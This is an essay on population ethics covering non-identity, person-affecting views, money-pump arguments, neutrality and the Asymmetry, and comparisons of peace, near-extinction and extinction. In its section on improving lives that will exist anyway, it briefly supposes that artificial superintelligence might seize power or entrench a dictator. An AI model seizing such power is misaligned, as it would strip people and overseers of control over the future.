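Parfit doubted that rights could explain the whole objection. He recalled a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If he had a right to a better start, he could waive it. Members of Group D might waive theirs too, though we can't assume they all would.

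Suppose also that Depletion leaves Group D at 75 instead of 50. Its members would be much better off than we are, and it is hard to see how they could have a right to 100. Yet the later population would have 250 billion fewer units of welfare than under Conservation. Someone who relies on rights alone cannot object to this milder depletion.

Others appeal to a kind of harm that does not require making anyone worse off. Elizabeth Harman argues that causing someone pain or disease harms that person even if they could not have existed without it. This would explain why a policy that leaves Group D sick is wrong. It would explain less if they are healthy and have only missed out on something much better.

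Parfit's comparison of two women is a problem for both approaches. Any child Sarah has will die at forty of a disease that causes no earlier symptoms. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most of us think Sarah may have a child but Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare does not wait, she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers. The objection to Clare's choice must therefore involve the child she could have had instead, and an account based only on how she treats her actual child leaves this out.

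### The far future without necessary people

The non-identity problem leaves a necessitarian with almost no basis for judging the far future. Once the last person who would exist whichever policy is chosen has died, later welfare counts only through its effects on people who were necessary, such as the comfort someone alive now takes in expecting their descendants to do well. On the strong view, no distant outcome is worse than another if they have no people in common and all the lives are good. A weak view can still rank such outcomes, but only by using its impersonal part.

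*Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* quotes a 1983 passage in which Parfit said he would be "tempted to suppress the argument". He did not want people to conclude from it that they could be less concerned about the remote effects of social policies.

In the 2019 essay that reported Michael Plant's case for concentrating on short-run effects, Carl Shulman argued that person-affecting views need not have this consequence. His argument rests on four assumptions:

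1. The welfare of necessary beings counts equally whenever it occurs, and we should add it up.
2. We should judge options by their expected results, even when the largest results are unlikely.
3. There is a reasonable chance that some necessary beings will live for an extremely long time, or that there will be extremely many of them.
4. We can influence how their lives go, in a direction we can predict.

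If these hold, most of what is at stake for necessary beings could lie in the far future. For instance, technology might extend the lives of people who already exist. Shulman quotes Nick Bostrom, who thought it overconfident to put the chance of the required breakthroughs happening in our time below about 1 per cent.

Suppose the eight billion people now alive have 40 ordinary years left each, or 320 billion years in total. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that a tenth of them will live another million years. That adds 0.01 × 800 million × 1 million = 8 trillion expected years, 25 times the ordinary total. One project would give everybody an extra year, adding eight billion years in total. A second would raise the chance of very long lives from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, adding 80 billion expected years. A necessitarian who accepts the four assumptions should choose the second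 project, although its benefits lie almost entirely in the far future.

The result depends heavily on how long people would live. At the same probabilities, the extra lifespan must exceed 40,000 years to outweigh the ordinary total. An extra 1,000 years each would add only eight billion expected years, a fortieth of that total. The conclusion can therefore be resisted by a necessitarian who thinks that additional years eventually lose most of their value, or by someone who doubts that a being who shares none of my memories or aims after a million years is still me. The assumption about influence is also weak, since I chose the increase of a hundredth of a percentage point only to make the example work.

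Long lives would matter for Depletion too. Suppose 80 million people alive today, one in a hundred, will survive into the depleted period. The present generation's total gain of 16 billion units equals 200 units per survivor. If Depletion makes each ordinary lifetime's worth of years in that period 50 units worse, survivors who live through more than four such lifetimes each lose more than 200 units. Depletion is then worse for the survivors, and worse overall for the people who exist either way.

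Shulman's other possibilities involve more necessary beings. Our actions cannot affect who is born in a distant civilisation until some physical influence from Earth arrives, and nothing travels faster than light. If a civilisation exists 10,000 light-years away, everyone born there in the next 10,000 years is a necessary being relative to what we do today. But a ship leaving now at half the speed of light would take 20,000 years to arrive. Our visit could help or harm these beings only if some of them lived for at least 10,000 years after light leaving Earth today reached them. We would also need some idea now of whether the visit would do them good. A presentist would count only those who are already alive.

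Copying minds could also increase the number of necessary people if each copy counts as a continuation of the original person. Thornley's case of Anna requires person-affecting views to decide whether it does. If Lefty and Righty count fully, a necessary person could have an enormous number of successors whose welfare matters, but if division is a kind of death, copying would not increase the number of necessary people in this way.

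Shulman accepts that the stakes remain smaller than on views that count everyone, because most future beings would probably still be contingent. His argument gives a necessitarian reason to care how particular survivors fare in the distant future, but no reason to care how well Groups C and D live unless they affect those survivors.

### Improving lives that will exist anyway

Person-affecting views tend to treat early extinction as no loss in itself, so Greaves and MacAskill look for choices whose long-run value does not depend on adding people. Their example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human abilities in almost every domain. Such a system might seize power, or help a dictator keep it indefinitely. Civilisation could remain very large in either case, so preventing these outcomes would improve future lives without necessarily changing how many there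 are.

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill assume a total view when they first estimate the benefits. With 10¹⁴ expected future lives, the lowest of their three estimates, spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, while spending it on bed nets saves about 0.025 lives. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind, and their figures for AI safety rest on their own judgments about how large the risk is and how far money reduces it.

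Their claim that a large population will exist either way is ambiguous. Parfit noticed a similar ambiguity in the statement that a general always makes his side the winning side, which could mean that he wins his battles or that he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. In the depletion case, ten billion later people exist whichever policy the community chooses, but no particular one of them exists under both policies. Preventing a lasting dictatorship would alter who meets whom at least as much as a resource policy would, so it too would mostly lead to *different* people having better lives.

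Greaves and MacAskill recognise in a note that narrow person-affecting views conflict with their claim, because those views treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable. They call the views implausible for that reason, but this is not a new argument to someone who already accepts that Depletion is no worse than Conservation. Their claim does hold on Parfit's Wide Principle and on views that match people across outcomes. It can also hold on a weak view that gives contingent people enough weight.

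The disagreement narrows if the worse future would be terrible. Suppose a dictatorship left everyone in Group D at −10. The Asymmetry would then give us a reason to prevent it, even though those people would otherwise never exist. A strict necessitarian would still count only its effects on people who exist either way, including anyone alive today who lived to see it.

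## A cycle of trades over a person who might exist

The circular ranking of Tom, Dick and Harry came from giving some people extra weight, but neutrality can also produce a circular ranking, even when only one person is involved. In *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Rohin Shah (2022) imagines three worlds that differ only in whether Alice exists and how happy she is. She never exists in World 1, is slightly happy in World 2, and is very happy in World 3.

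Suppose Omar accepts Narveson's slogan. He thinks it is good to improve Alice's life if she is going to exist, but he is neutral about whether she exists. Before Alice's parents conceive her, a trader makes him three offers, and he accepts them all.

| Trade | Payment | Omar's running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| World 1 to World 2 | receives $0.01 | +$0.01 |
| World 2 to World 3 | pays $1.00 | −$0.99 |
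| World 3 to World 1 | receives $0.01 | −$0.98 |

The first and third trades affect only whether Alice exists, so Omar accepts each one to gain a cent. In the second trade she exists either way, and he pays a dollar because he thinks the improvement in her life is worth more than that. He ends where he started, but 98 cents poorer. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a *money pump*.

Omar still ends up with a loss if he discounts Alice's life instead of ignoring it. In Shah's second version, her very happy life is worth 2 units, but Omar divides the value of creating a happy person by ten, so creating Alice is worth only 0.2 to him. He moves to World 2 for nothing, gives up 1 unit to reach World 3, and then accepts half a unit to return to World 1, for a net loss of half a unit.

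Nobody is likely to meet such a trader, but the trades matter because they expose a fault in how Omar ranks the worlds. If World 1 is exactly as good as both World 2 and World 3, then Worlds 2 and 3 must be equally good. Omar thinks World 3 is better, so his ranking is not *transitive*.

### Broome's objection to neutrality

Broome uses the same three-way comparison to argue that "neutral" cannot mean "equally good", except at a single level of well-being. If adding Alice at level 50 leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding her at 60 must make it better and adding her at 40 must make it worse. But people drawn to neutrality are drawn to it across a wide range of good lives.

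Critical-level utilitarianism, a theory developed by economists, uses a single level of this kind. It adds up how far each person's well-being is above or below the level. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, objects that no level seems right. A low level implies that existing people should make sacrifices to create someone whose life would be only modestly good, and a high level implies that they should make sacrifices to *prevent* such a life, although neutrality was supposed to rule out both implications.

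### Treating the worlds as incomparable

Omar could say that World 1 is neither better nor worse than the other two, and not equally good either. Someone could say the same about a human future and an AI-only one, whose populations also differ. The standard example of such a pair is the choice Jean-Paul Sartre's student faced between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, yet they were not equally good. Being neither better nor worse need not be transitive, so Omar can prefer World 3 to World 2 without contradiction.

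Broome's main objection is that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets out the objection with a small example:

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding Cain at level 1 is neutral, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, because Cain gains more than Eve loses and the result is more equal. So A is not better than C, since otherwise it would also be better than B. Yet moving from A to C harms Eve, and the only other change is the addition of Cain, which is supposed to be neutral, so his existence has cancelled her loss. A good life can even cancel a bad one. In a case from Broome, adding one person at level 3 and another at −1 is neutral overall if every good life falls within the neutral range.

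The consequences for policy are large. Broome expects climate change to kill tens of millions of people and to alter the size of every later generation. If population changes are neutral in this greedy way, they will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that climate change is not bad. He thinks this conclusion is absurd, so he rejects neutrality as a claim about goodness.

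Rabinowicz defends the incomparability reading. A defender can fairly point out that incomparable options always remain incomparable after some gains and losses. Sartre's student would not have found his choice any easier if someone had offered him ten francs to stay at home. But ten francs is a small gain, and here the options would have to remain incomparable despite tens of millions of deaths. The student also faced a clash between two values, patriotism and love of his mother. Broome sees no such clash when the only difference is one extra person, so the incomparability itself needs an explanation.

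Incomparability does not fully protect Omar from bad trades either. Suppose he starts with World 3. He may swap it for World 1, since neither is better, and then swap World 1 for World 2 for the same reason. Alice is now worse off than she would have been in World 3, and nobody is better off. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that Omar is not forced into such a sequence, since he could decline either swap. Omar could also follow a precautionary rule of never giving up an option for a position that could lead to something worse than that option but not to anything better.

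Gustafsson then designs a sequence of offers that exploits people who follow this rule. In Alice's case, Omar starts with World 3 and knows that four offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the trading.

1. Keep World 3 and pay $1.
2. Keep World 3 and pay $2.
3. Switch to World 1 for free.
4. Switch to World 1 and pay $1.

At the fourth offer he might go either way, because World 3 and World 1 minus a dollar are incomparable. So he would accept the third, since refusing it could cost him a dollar and could not get him anything he prefers to World 1. At the second offer he is therefore choosing between World 3 minus $2 and World 1, and again he might go either way. Refusing the first offer is risky, because he might end up paying $2, and no later outcome is better than World 3 minus $1. So he accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for World 3, which he could have kept for free by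 refusing every offer.

This pump needs stronger assumptions than Shah's. The most doubtful is that Omar must judge each offer only by what he can still obtain. If he may decide at the start to keep World 3 and then do so, the later offers pose no risk to him.

### Looking ahead

The obvious weakness in Shah's original trades is that Omar never asks what comes next. If he knows about all three offers, surely he should refuse the first cent.

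If Omar plans carefully, however, he accepts the first trade and refuses the second. He knows that if he paid the dollar to reach World 3, he would then accept a cent to return to World 1, ending up 98 cents down. He would rather stay in World 2 with his cent. He loses no money, but Alice gets the modest life. He would gladly have paid a dollar to improve it, and he refuses only because he can't trust himself not to trade away her existence afterwards.

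*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) gives a different order of offers that exploits Omar even when he plans ahead. In a version with Shah's prices, Omar starts in World 1, and the offers stop once he accepts one.

| Offer | Result if Omar accepts |
|---|---|
| First | World 1, minus $0.98 |
| Second | World 3, minus $0.99 |
| Third | World 2, plus $0.01 |
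| He refuses all three | World 1 |

He would accept the third offer for the cent. Knowing this, he would accept the second, because a dollar is a good price for improving Alice's life. Knowing that, he would accept the first, because he is neutral about Alice and it is a cent cheaper. He would then have paid 98 cents to stay in World 1, when he could have stayed there for free.

Omar could escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. An earlier paper by Rabinowicz, *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), grants that nobody can exploit a person who chooses this way, but denies that rationality requires it, suggesting that rationality applies to actions one at a time. The resolution is also awkward because, at the last offer, Omar has to turn down a free cent for a change he claims to be neutral about.

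### Letting the options matter

Perhaps he has a reason to turn it down. Broome describes a couple who can remain childless, have a child at level 1, or have the same child at level 2. Most people would say the couple may remain childless, but should give the child the better life if they have her. If level 2 were impossible, it would be acceptable to have her at level 1. So whether the couple may have her at level 1 depends on their other options.

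The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed a two-stage procedure that gives these answers. The couple first group their options by who exists in them and pick the best option in each group, counting all of those people equally. They then compare the options they picked, giving less weight, or none, to people who do not yet exist. For Omar, World 3 minus 99 cents beats World 2 plus a cent at the first stage. World 1 then beats World 3 minus 99 cents at the second stage, because only the money counts. If he considers every outcome and decides once, he therefore refuses the first trade.

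The procedure has odd results in other cases. Suppose parents at level 4 have one child and are thinking about a second.

| Option | First child | Second child |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unequal | 6 | 1 |
| One child | 5 | never exists |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

If only One Child and Unequal are possible, and the second child gets no weight at the final stage, the parents choose Unequal, which is better for the child they have. If Equal also becomes possible, it eliminates Unequal at the first stage and then loses to One Child. The parents switch from Unequal to One Child because of an option they do not take. Broome is willing to accept that, since our intuitions seem to work similarly. He finds it harder to accept that the switch depends on the second child being the same person in Unequal and Equal. If they are different children, Equal no longer eliminates Unequal, and the parents choose Unequal.

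A further problem is that Omar's options shrink as he refuses offers. By the last offer in the second series, World 3 is no longer available. If he considers only the remaining options, he will take the cent, and the reasoning that cost him 98 cents still applies. To avoid the loss, he must keep caring that Alice *could* have had a better life. He must treat World 2 after refusing to pay for World 3 as a different and worse outcome than World 2 when nothing better was possible.

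Gustafsson warns against this kind of move because, if we may redescribe outcomes however we like, no series of choices will count as irrational. He therefore allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference. In one of his examples, staying at home may show cowardice when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is visiting Rome, and a person can reasonably care about being a coward.

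Omar has a good case for a similar distinction. Alice has a complaint against him if he could have given her a much better life for a dollar and chose not to, but not if he had no such option. Someone who wants above all to avoid such complaints will refuse every offer in the second series, including the final cent, and keep World 1 for nothing. This is probably the best reply, because it makes the dependence on options part of a person-affecting idea that people already find attractive. It still gives no objection to Depletion, since the people born under that policy could not have had better lives.

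Shah concedes that many academic views escape his argument. He is targeting the intuition as people without a background in philosophy tend to hold it. Presentists and necessitarians refuse to pay the dollar, because Alice does not yet exist and need never exist. An actualist may refuse the third trade, because Alice will then exist and her happiness will count. Shah described several of these positions to someone new to population ethics, who found them ridiculous and preferred the view that leads to the cycle. So the argument gives people like Omar a reason to revise their view, but they could switch to one of these other person-affecting views instead of giving up the approach.

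### Before and after Alice exists

Charlie Steiner, commenting online on Greaves's work, raised a separate problem about time. Suppose you are indifferent today to creating a happy or a sad person in your guest bedroom. You are then indifferent between certain arrangements of the atoms in that room. If the person exists tomorrow, you will care a great deal which arrangement it is. Your ranking will have changed overnight in a way you could have predicted, even though no one led you through a cycle of trades.

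This problem affects views that avoid Shah's cycle. Suppose Omar is now a strict necessitarian. On Monday he can leave Alice uncreated, create her slightly happy and receive a cent, or create her very happy and receive nothing. Alice is a contingent person, so he takes the cent. On Tuesday she exists whatever he does, so he pays a dollar to make her very happy. He ends up 99 cents poorer than if he had created her very happy on Monday.

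If Omar foresaw what he would do on Tuesday, he would not take the cent on those terms, but his preferences on Monday and Tuesday would still conflict. If he realised it only after taking the cent, he would pay anything under a dollar on Monday to make it impossible for him to help Alice on Tuesday.

Broome finds the same conflict in the family with two children. Before the second child is conceived, the parents should try to bring about Unequal rather than Equal, for the sake of the first child. Afterwards they should try to bring about Equal, which has the larger total for the two children. He finds it implausible that their duty should reverse at conception. In his later essay, Broome objects more generally to letting value depend on the date of the judgement, because someone could do exactly what he ought while knowing that he will later have a duty to undo it.

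### What a stable ranking requires

Omar can avoid all these troubles by ranking complete histories once and keeping to that ranking. The ranking can take account of things like Alice's complaint if he includes them in his descriptions of the histories. If he always prefers the higher-ranked history, no series of offers he foresees can lead him to pay for what he already had, and his later self will not want to undo his choices. The arguments do not prove that he must choose this way, since he could accept incomparability and rely on resolute plans. But a plan that covers every offer in advance would guide his choices much as a ranking would.

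None of this determines what the ranking should be. Suppose Omar gives each world a value in dollars and thinks World 3 is worth $1.50 more than World 2, so we can set World 2 at $0 and World 3 at $1.50. Consistency then requires only that World 1 also have a fixed value. At $0, he is neutral about adding a slightly happy Alice and in favour of adding a very happy one. At $1.50, he is neutral about the very happy Alice and against the slightly happy one. He could also put World 1 at minus $100, because he badly wants Alice to exist, or at $5, because he would rather she never did. None of these values exposes him to a money pump.

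The same holds for larger worlds. The total view ranks them consistently, and so does a rule that places every world with humans in it above every world without them, or the reverse of that rule. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Shah with a more general point, that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because an agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Reasons for preferring one ranking to another must therefore come from something other than consistency. For example, *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two views that could each guide a consistent agent. One is the aim of maximising the number of happy lives, and the other is the idea that humanity has a final value of its own, to which sustaining it is the fitting response.

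A commenter on *The problem with person-affecting views* asks why we should expect to be able to rate every possible world as impartially good or bad. Omar doesn't need to rate worlds this way, because someone can prefer one world to another without claiming that either is impartially good or bad.

A person-affecting ranking can be consistent too if it has a fixed starting point. Omar could list everyone alive today and rank each possible history by how well it goes for the people on the list. Unless Worlds 1, 2 and 3 differed in their effects on those people, they would always tie, and he would never pay to move between them. Steiner thought an agent with changing person-affecting preferences might end up in this position after one of its successive selves fixed its own ranking in place and abandoned the person-affecting view itself.

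But Omar can never add anyone to the list. If Alice is born next year and needs an operation when she is ten, his ranking gives no weight to her recovery except through its effects on people alive today. A friend who made her own list by the same principle two years later would include Alice, and would disagree with Omar only because of the date. Omar could avoid these results by adding Alice when she is born, but then his ranking would change and the conflict between Monday and Tuesday would return.

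## Peace, near-extinction and extinction compared

Omar's fixed list of everyone alive today would give him a quick answer to a question that Parfit raised near the end of *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive
3. a nuclear war that kills all of them

Peace is clearly the best of these outcomes and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the bigger drop is between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people, or between that war and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to choose the first, because it includes nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was very much bigger. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so almost all of human history could still lie ahead for the survivors'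 descendants, and extinction would prevent it.

### The outcomes in numbers

This example compares three outcomes called Peace, Near-Extinction and Extinction. In Peace, the eight billion people alive now have a lifetime welfare of 95 each. Anyone who dies in the war has 50, and each of the 80 million survivors in Near-Extinction has 60. Humanity recovers fully in Near-Extinction, so a trillion people live later in both that outcome and Peace. Of these, 990 billion have lives worth 95 and 10 billion have wretched lives worth −100.

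The table adds Last Generation, in which everyone alive now lives out a good life worth 100 units and nobody has children. The table's figures are in billions of units.

| Outcome | People alive now | Later good lives | Later bad lives | Total view | Necessitarian view | Simple Asymmetry |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Peace | 760 | 94,050 | −1,000 | 93,810 | 760 | −240 |
| Near-Extinction | 400.8 | 94,050 | −1,000 | 93,450.8 | 400.8 | −599.2 |
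| Extinction | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Last Generation | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

On the total view, Near-Extinction is about 359 billion units worse than Peace, and Extinction is about 93,051 billion units worse than Near-Extinction. Parfit's claim therefore holds by a factor of about 260. It would still hold with only four billion later people, half the present population, at the same average quality of life. It is more sensitive to how well humanity recovers. If the war permanently halved the number of people who live later, the drop from Peace to Near-Extinction would almost equal the drop from Near-Extinction to Extinction, and after a worse recovery it would be larger.

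A necessitarian considers only the eight billion people who exist in every outcome. The drop from Peace to Near-Extinction is still about 359 billion units, but the drop from Near-Extinction to Extinction is only 0.8 billion, the ten extra units that each survivor would have had. Parfit expected most people to agree that the first drop is larger. Extinction still matters on this view, because the war takes 45 units from everyone alive.

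The last column uses the simplest way of turning the Asymmetry into a ranking. It counts the people alive now in full, subtracts the later bad lives, and gives the later good lives a value of zero. This overturns even the part of the ranking that Parfit took for granted. A war that kills everyone ranks above Peace, and Near-Extinction is the worst outcome because it has both the deaths and the wretched lives. Extinction ranks above Peace if more than 3.6 billion (0.36 per cent) of the trillion later lives are wretched.

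Last Generation lets us judge the empty future separately from the killing. The necessitarian, who ranked Extinction far below Peace, ranks Last Generation above Peace because everyone alive gains five units. On the total view, Last Generation is nearly as bad as Extinction. The killing accounts for only 400 billion of the 93,410 billion units that separate Peace from Extinction. Some people who agree with Parfit about the bigger drop may find that figure hard to accept. But it concerns only how good the outcomes are, and someone who accepts it can still think that killing a person is far more wrong than declining to have a child.

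People could also stop having children because they had no choice. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, describes terrorists who release a virus that sterilises everyone but does not otherwise harm their health, so that humans are extinct within 150 years. Someone with a person-affecting view can condemn the terrorists on behalf of everyone who wanted children or wanted civilisation to continue. In a second case, Voluntary Extinction, all people decide together to have no children. The decision upsets nobody and leaves everyone a little better off, so there is no one on whose behalf to object. Beckstead follows Larry Temkin in thinking that this would still be bad.

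### Whether the Asymmetry favours an empty future

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the Asymmetry counts in favour of extinction. If we carry on having children, a few of the billions who follow will be miserable, and under the Asymmetry the happiness of the others cannot make up for their misery, so it would be better to stop.

Beckstead extends this thought with a story about space explorers who find a planet with no sentient life. Their best analysis suggests that very happy beings will soon evolve there, though there is a small chance that a few of them would have lives not worth living. The planet has no resources the explorers want, so they destroy it to be safe. On a strict asymmetric view, they seem to have done the right thing, because the planet's future could have been bad but not good.

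Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that Holtug's conclusion follows only with the further assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing always adds up to a bad thing, which Frick calls the Decomposition Principle. Anyone who accepts the Asymmetry already has a reason to reject that principle, because if adding good lives is neither better nor worse, then adding them can cancel a loss. Broome called this greedy neutrality.

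Mogensen's example starts with one person at level 5. Adding two people at level 1 is neutral, so the one-person world is not better than the world with three. If the two added lives are then changed to −1 and 5, one person loses two units and the other gains four, which seems an improvement overall. The one-person world therefore can't be better than this last world either, although the last world contains a life not worth living.

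The same steps apply to the figures in the table. If we add a trillion people to Last Generation, each with a life worth 1, neutrality implies that the enlarged world is not worse than the original. The enlarged world contains 1,800 billion units of welfare. Peace could contain exactly the same people and has 93,810 billion units, so it is better than the enlarged world. It follows that Peace is not worse than Last Generation, despite its ten billion wretched lives. Someone could deny that a large gain for most people outweighs misery for a few, but that objection comes from a view about suffering rather than from the Asymmetry.

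"Not worse" is much weaker than "better", however, and Mogensen acknowledges in his 2023 report that greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. Suppose one person rises from level 5 to level 6 and a second person comes into existence at level 1. It would have been better for both to be at 5. But a world with both at 5 is not better than the original, since it only adds a good life, so the world with 6 and 1 can't be better than the original either, despite the first person's gain. Neutrality may also cancel the value that someone places on humanity's survival for other reasons, such as the worth of humanity itself.

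For the outcomes in the table, the result is worse than Mogensen's small example suggests. Imagine that the war kills everyone alive at level 50, but a trillion people with lives worth 100 follow, perhaps from frozen embryos. By neutrality, this outcome is not better than Extinction. If the trillion are the same people who would have lived later in Peace, it is better than Peace, with 100,400 billion units against 93,810 billion. So Peace is not better than Extinction. Greedy neutrality doesn't imply that a war that kills everyone is better than Peace, but it does imply that such a war is not worse. This is hard to accept, and it resembles Broome's complaint that greedy neutrality stops us from calling climate change bad.

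Mogensen also uses his reply against David Benatar. Benatar holds that the pain in a person's life counts against starting it, while the pleasure does not count in favour. He infers that coming into existence is always a net harm if the life contains any pain, and concludes that it would be better if there were no more people. But he also grants that a life of mild pleasure and no pain, such as one with two periods at level 1, is no worse than never existing. A life with one blissful period at 5 followed by a slightly painful one at −1 seems better than that, and if it is, it can't be worse than never existing. Benatar could avoid this conclusion only by denying that some pain is ever worth enduring for greater happiness later.

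These replies are about which worlds are better, so in principle they still hold when further options are added, and it doesn't matter whether anyone could bring about the world with the frozen embryos. But they give little help to someone who has to choose. A version of Peace with 100 billion wretched lives instead of 10 billion is plainly worse than Peace, yet the reasoning above implies that it is not worse than Last Generation. So a person could move from Peace to Last Generation and then to this third world, and end up with 90 billion more wretched lives, just as Omar could go wrong with his free swaps.

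In 2022, Frick tried to repair the view by letting the goodness of an outcome depend on which other outcomes are possible. Creating someone at level 1 would then make things worse if that person could have had level 4, because it would be unjust to them. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise naturally, without anyone choosing them. There would then be no injustice, and it is hard to see why that should change how the same two outcomes compare.

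### Reasons that permit and reasons that require

Another reply is about what we ought to do rather than about goodness. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) tries to build a complete theory of choice around the Asymmetry. In one of his cases, Adam, who represents the present generation, has a good life whatever happens. We can either add all three of Eve, Cain and Abel or add none of them. Eve and Cain would have good lives, but Abel's would be at welfare level −1. If we consider only complaints, Abel would have one if we created the three, and nobody would have one if we didn't. That seems to require us not to create them and, on a larger scale, to let humanity end.

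In a talk on the paper, Thomas borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require us to do something and reasons that merely justify doing it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require anyone to create them, but they may justify creating them along with Abel, in which case either choice is permissible. This fits how most people think about parenthood. They believe that nobody has to have children, and that the small chance a child will be miserable doesn't make having one wrong.

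Thomas then sketches a view on which we compare two options by adding up three quantities. The first is the difference in welfare for people who exist in both. The second is the difference for contingent people, so far as their numbers match. The third is the welfare of any surplus people in one option, which counts only if it is bad. The living have 760 billion units of welfare in Peace and 400 billion in Extinction, and the trillion surplus people in Peace have good lives on balance, so their welfare doesn't count. We therefore ought to choose Peace over Extinction. But the living have 800 billion units in Last Generation, so on this view we ought to choose it over Peace. Thomas calls this a hard view because good new lives never justify a loss to people who exist anyway. On a soft view, either choice would be acceptable.

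Under the soft version, we are no longer obliged to end humanity to prevent ten billion wretched lives, but we are still obliged to end it if each living person would gain five units. Many people who accept the Asymmetry would probably prefer it for that reason.

In the talk, Thomas sets aside choices with more than two options. His paper shows why they are difficult:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
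|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stop | 100 | never exists | never exists |
| Continue | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Sacrifice | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose Continue over Stop, because Adam gains and the new people have good lives. We ought to choose Sacrifice over Continue, because the same three people exist in both and their total wellbeing is higher in Sacrifice. Yet it is at least permissible to choose Stop over Sacrifice, and on a hard view we ought to, since Adam is better off in Stop and we have no duty to create Eve and Cain. On the hard view, then, for each option there is another we ought to choose over it, so comparing them in pairs doesn't tell us which to pick.

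McDermott's harm-minimisation view, a theory based on complaints, can handle such cases by adding up how much better off each person could have been and choosing the option with the smallest total. It is close to Omar's best reply to the money pumps. Thomas tests it with an example from Jacob Ross. Adam can live alone at 10, live at 20 with Eve also at 20, or suffer at −200 so that Eve can have 100. Living together at 20 seems obviously right. But Eve could then complain of missing out on 80 units, whereas Adam living alone could complain of missing only 10, so the theory implies that he should live alone. If Adam is the present generation, it implies that humanity should end itself, and accept a worse life while doing so, because one of the other options is a monstrous sacrifice that nobody should make.

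Thomas turns instead to voting theory, where majorities can also form cycles. In Markus Schulze's "beatpath" method, one option can defeat another through a chain of victories, and a chain is as strong as its weakest victory. An option drops out if another option has a stronger chain against it than it has against that option. Suppose the strength of each victory is the welfare in its favour. Sacrifice then defeats Continue by 30, Continue defeats Stop by 5, and Stop defeats Sacrifice by 5. Continue's only chain against Sacrifice runs through Stop and has a strength of 5, so Continue drops out. Stop and Sacrifice have equally strong chains against each other, so both remain.

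The method always leaves at least one option permissible. But on these figures, Adam may end humanity or give up five units for the future, yet he may not choose the option that is best for him and gives everyone else an excellent life. So Thomas's reply can extend to cases with more than two options, but the distinction between justifying and requiring does not settle such cases by itself, and the method that does can give odd verdicts.

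### Beckstead's dilemma about weights

Beckstead argues in his dissertation that the path along which our descendants develop over millions of years or more matters most from a global perspective. He regards person-affecting views as one of the two strongest objections to this claim. His main evidence against strict views, which ignore the welfare of good contingent lives altogether, comes from cases of extinction. He thinks these views were made to fit a narrow range of judgments about having children, and that their implications for extinction are an unintended side effect.

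Mogensen and Thomas weaken part of this case by showing that the Asymmetry need not make a mostly happy future worse than an empty one, or forbid us to bring it about. Thomas can also answer a related objection about risk. Beckstead imagines a woman who can have either a child with a 99.99 per cent chance of flourishing and a tiny chance of a life not worth living, or a child whose life will certainly be neutral. A strict asymmetric view seems to favour the neutral life, because on that view the gamble has only a downside. Thomas looks at expected welfare, and on the view sketched above the woman should take the gamble, even if a different child would be born in each case. But neither of them shows that the happy future is better than the empty one, which is the conclusion Beckstead wants.

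Discounting contingent people without ignoring them does give that result. In the table, Peace is better than Last Generation as long as later good lives count for more than about 1.1 per cent of their full value. Even a very low weight therefore deals with extinction, as Beckstead accepts. His objection is that no weight works well everywhere:

- If good contingent lives have a low weight and bad ones count in full, a mostly happy world can still be worse than an empty one. With a weight of 5 per cent, a future in which 95 people in every hundred are at 100 and the other five at −100 comes out slightly negative. Beckstead finds it very hard to believe that such a society would be worse than nothing.
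- If bad contingent lives have the same low weight, it can be better to create a child who will live in agony than to let an existing person suffer something much milder.
- If the weight is around one half, it would be better for a non-fatal disease to strike later and harm nearly twice as many people than to strike now. And halving the value of the future hardly reduces its importance when the future is so large.

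Beckstead allows that the other side has a good case too. A philanthropist can restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and everything else in a good life, so a view with no discount tends to favour paying the couples. Most people would find that wrong, and Beckstead admits that his own position has trouble avoiding this conclusion.

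The dilemma works against a single fixed weight, including the kind of partial weight Chappell proposed. But Beckstead doesn't claim to have covered every person-affecting view, and he leaves out Meacham's, for example. The case against strict views also rests on the judgment that Voluntary Extinction would be bad. A necessitarian who doesn't share that judgment has no reason to change their view. Beckstead can say only that such a person is unusual, and how unusual is partly an empirical question.

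### What people say when asked

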